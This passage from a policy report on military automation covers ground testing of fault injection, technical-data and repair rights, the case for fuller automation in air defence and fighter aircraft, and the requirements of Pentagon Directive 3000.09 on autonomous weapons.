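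Most of this testing can happen on the ground. Sullivan describes a Navy site in Philadelphia with a destroyer's propulsion system, where engineers reproduce faults from the fleet and try out new software without delaying a ship. Hawley's main complaint is that the Pentagon leaves most testing until a system is nearly complete, when there is rarely time or money to redesign it. Injecting faults into an early prototype can expose problems while engineers can still change the design. If they find a problem just before fielding, they are more likely to add instructions to the operator's manual.

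### Access to technical data and repair rights

A technician who follows a system's structure to find a fault needs an accurate description of that structure, and often software that can read its internal records. Military units don't always have these. Only the contractor's field engineers have tools that can find the F-35's mission-system resets, and the warning that might have helped the people on the Eielson call was in a manufacturer's newsletter.

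These cases suggest that access is valuable, but they do not show how many faults units would find with it. At Eielson, the manufacturer's engineers were on the call, yet no one mentioned the newsletter. Repair rights also would not have kept water out of the hydraulic fluid. Access probably helps most with recurring faults and with units far from the contractor's staff.

US law already gives the government broad rights to use technical data needed for operation, maintenance, installation or training, even if a company paid to develop the equipment. Those rights do not cover detailed manufacturing or process data, and the legal definition of technical data excludes computer software, where many faults in layered automation occur. The rights also do not ensure that units receive the data, so the government has to require delivery in the contract.

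Both chambers of Congress put wider repair provisions in their versions of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, but negotiators removed them before the act became law in December 2025. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the Army in April 2025 to seek repair rights in its contracts. Contractors object that such rules could expose trade secrets and discourage investment. The military may also have to pay more at the start for data it will not need for years, which is one reason programme managers leave it out of contracts.

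### The case for fuller automation

All these remedies assume that a person can do something useful in the time available. If 20 missiles arrive together and interceptors must be launched within 60 seconds, one operator who takes 5 seconds to approve each launch can approve 12. The other eight missiles get through, even if the operator makes no mistakes. Better displays might cut each approval to 4 seconds, but five missiles would still get through.

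Human checking may also add little even when there is time for it. People are poor at watching automation for long periods, and many accept a wrong diagnosis even after looking at the evidence against it. The Vincennes crew misread data that were largely correct. A person who approves every recommendation catches no errors, but adds delay and can be blamed when something goes wrong. On the F-16, six systems that warned the pilot did not reduce crashes, while the system that acts without the pilot has saved 13 people.

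*Give Fighter Aircraft Automatic Gun Engagement Software To Shoot Down Drones* (Rogoway, 2026) applies this argument to cheap attack drones. Guns cost far less to fire than guided rockets, but a pilot who attacks a small, slow drone risks hitting it, flying through its explosion or crashing into the ground. Rogoway suggests letting the aircraft's computer handle the whole gun engagement, a narrow, repetitive task of the kind that suits automation. A person or system still has to confirm that the target is a drone, and shells that miss can travel for miles.

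Whether a human check is worth its delay depends on what the crew is facing. The numbers below are invented to show the trade-off.

| For every 100 tracks labelled hostile | Scattered aircraft | Large missile attack |
|---|---|---|
| Tracks that are really friendly | 5 | 0.1 |
| Friendly tracks saved by the check | 2.5 (the crew catches half) | 0.01 (the crew catches a tenth) |
| Real threats that get through because of the delay | about 1 (1% of 95) | about 30 (30% of 99.9) |

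Against the aircraft, the check lets through about two threats for every five friendly tracks it saves, a trade-off many commanders would accept. Against the missile attack, it lets through about 3,000 threats for every friendly track it saves. A single rule for all targets would therefore work poorly.

Hawley accepts that this argument applies to large ballistic-missile attacks, in which operators who trust the system too little may hold it back. He objects to how the Army used Patriot's automatic mode, which was nearly all-or-nothing and gave operators few points where they could influence an engagement.

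Hawley also warns of a "dangerous middle ground", a phrase from the design researcher Donald Norman. Automation in this range is good enough that people stop practising and paying attention, but not good enough to work without them. In 2017 he thought weapons would stay in this range for the foreseeable future. AI has improved enormously since then, so his judgement of the technology is dated, but better AI does less to solve the problem of bad inputs. A more capable program aboard the Gettysburg could not have read an IFF reply that never reached it, though it might have compared the track with the carrier's landing schedule and found that a jet was due.

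To avoid the problems of partial automation, an armed force can either automate a narrow task fully, as the Air Force did with Auto GCAS, or give people enough time, information and practice to make a real decision. Adding a nominal approval step does neither. Hawley describes an automated system with an inadequately trained crew as "a de facto fully automated system".

### US policy on autonomous weapons

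The Pentagon's main policy is Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which it issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The directive does not require a person to approve every shot. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also makes specific demands in three areas:

- **Interfaces:** trained operators must be able to understand them readily, see feedback on the system's status, and follow clear procedures for turning functions on and off.
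- **Training:** the services must establish training, doctrine and procedures for each system.
- **Testing:** developers must test hardware and software rigorously under realistic conditions, including against an enemy who adapts, and test again after changes.

Most new autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials. The directive exempts from this requirement supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles and ships against attacks too fast or too large for people to handle individually. The exemption already makes fuller automation easier to approve in the cases where the argument for it is strongest.

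The requirements address many of the failures at issue in the Patriot and Gettysburg shootdowns, but they leave the details to each programme. The directive sets no minimum training time and no number of faults that a test must include. Rules this loose can be met in name only. Air-defence systems had long operated under a requirement for "positive human control", which nobody clearly defined, and Hawley saw officials claim to have met it when there was little more than "a warm body" at the console. The requirement to show system status could also be met without revealing a fault, because a console might correctly report that its own software is working while the data it receives from an IFF receiver or another ship are wrong.
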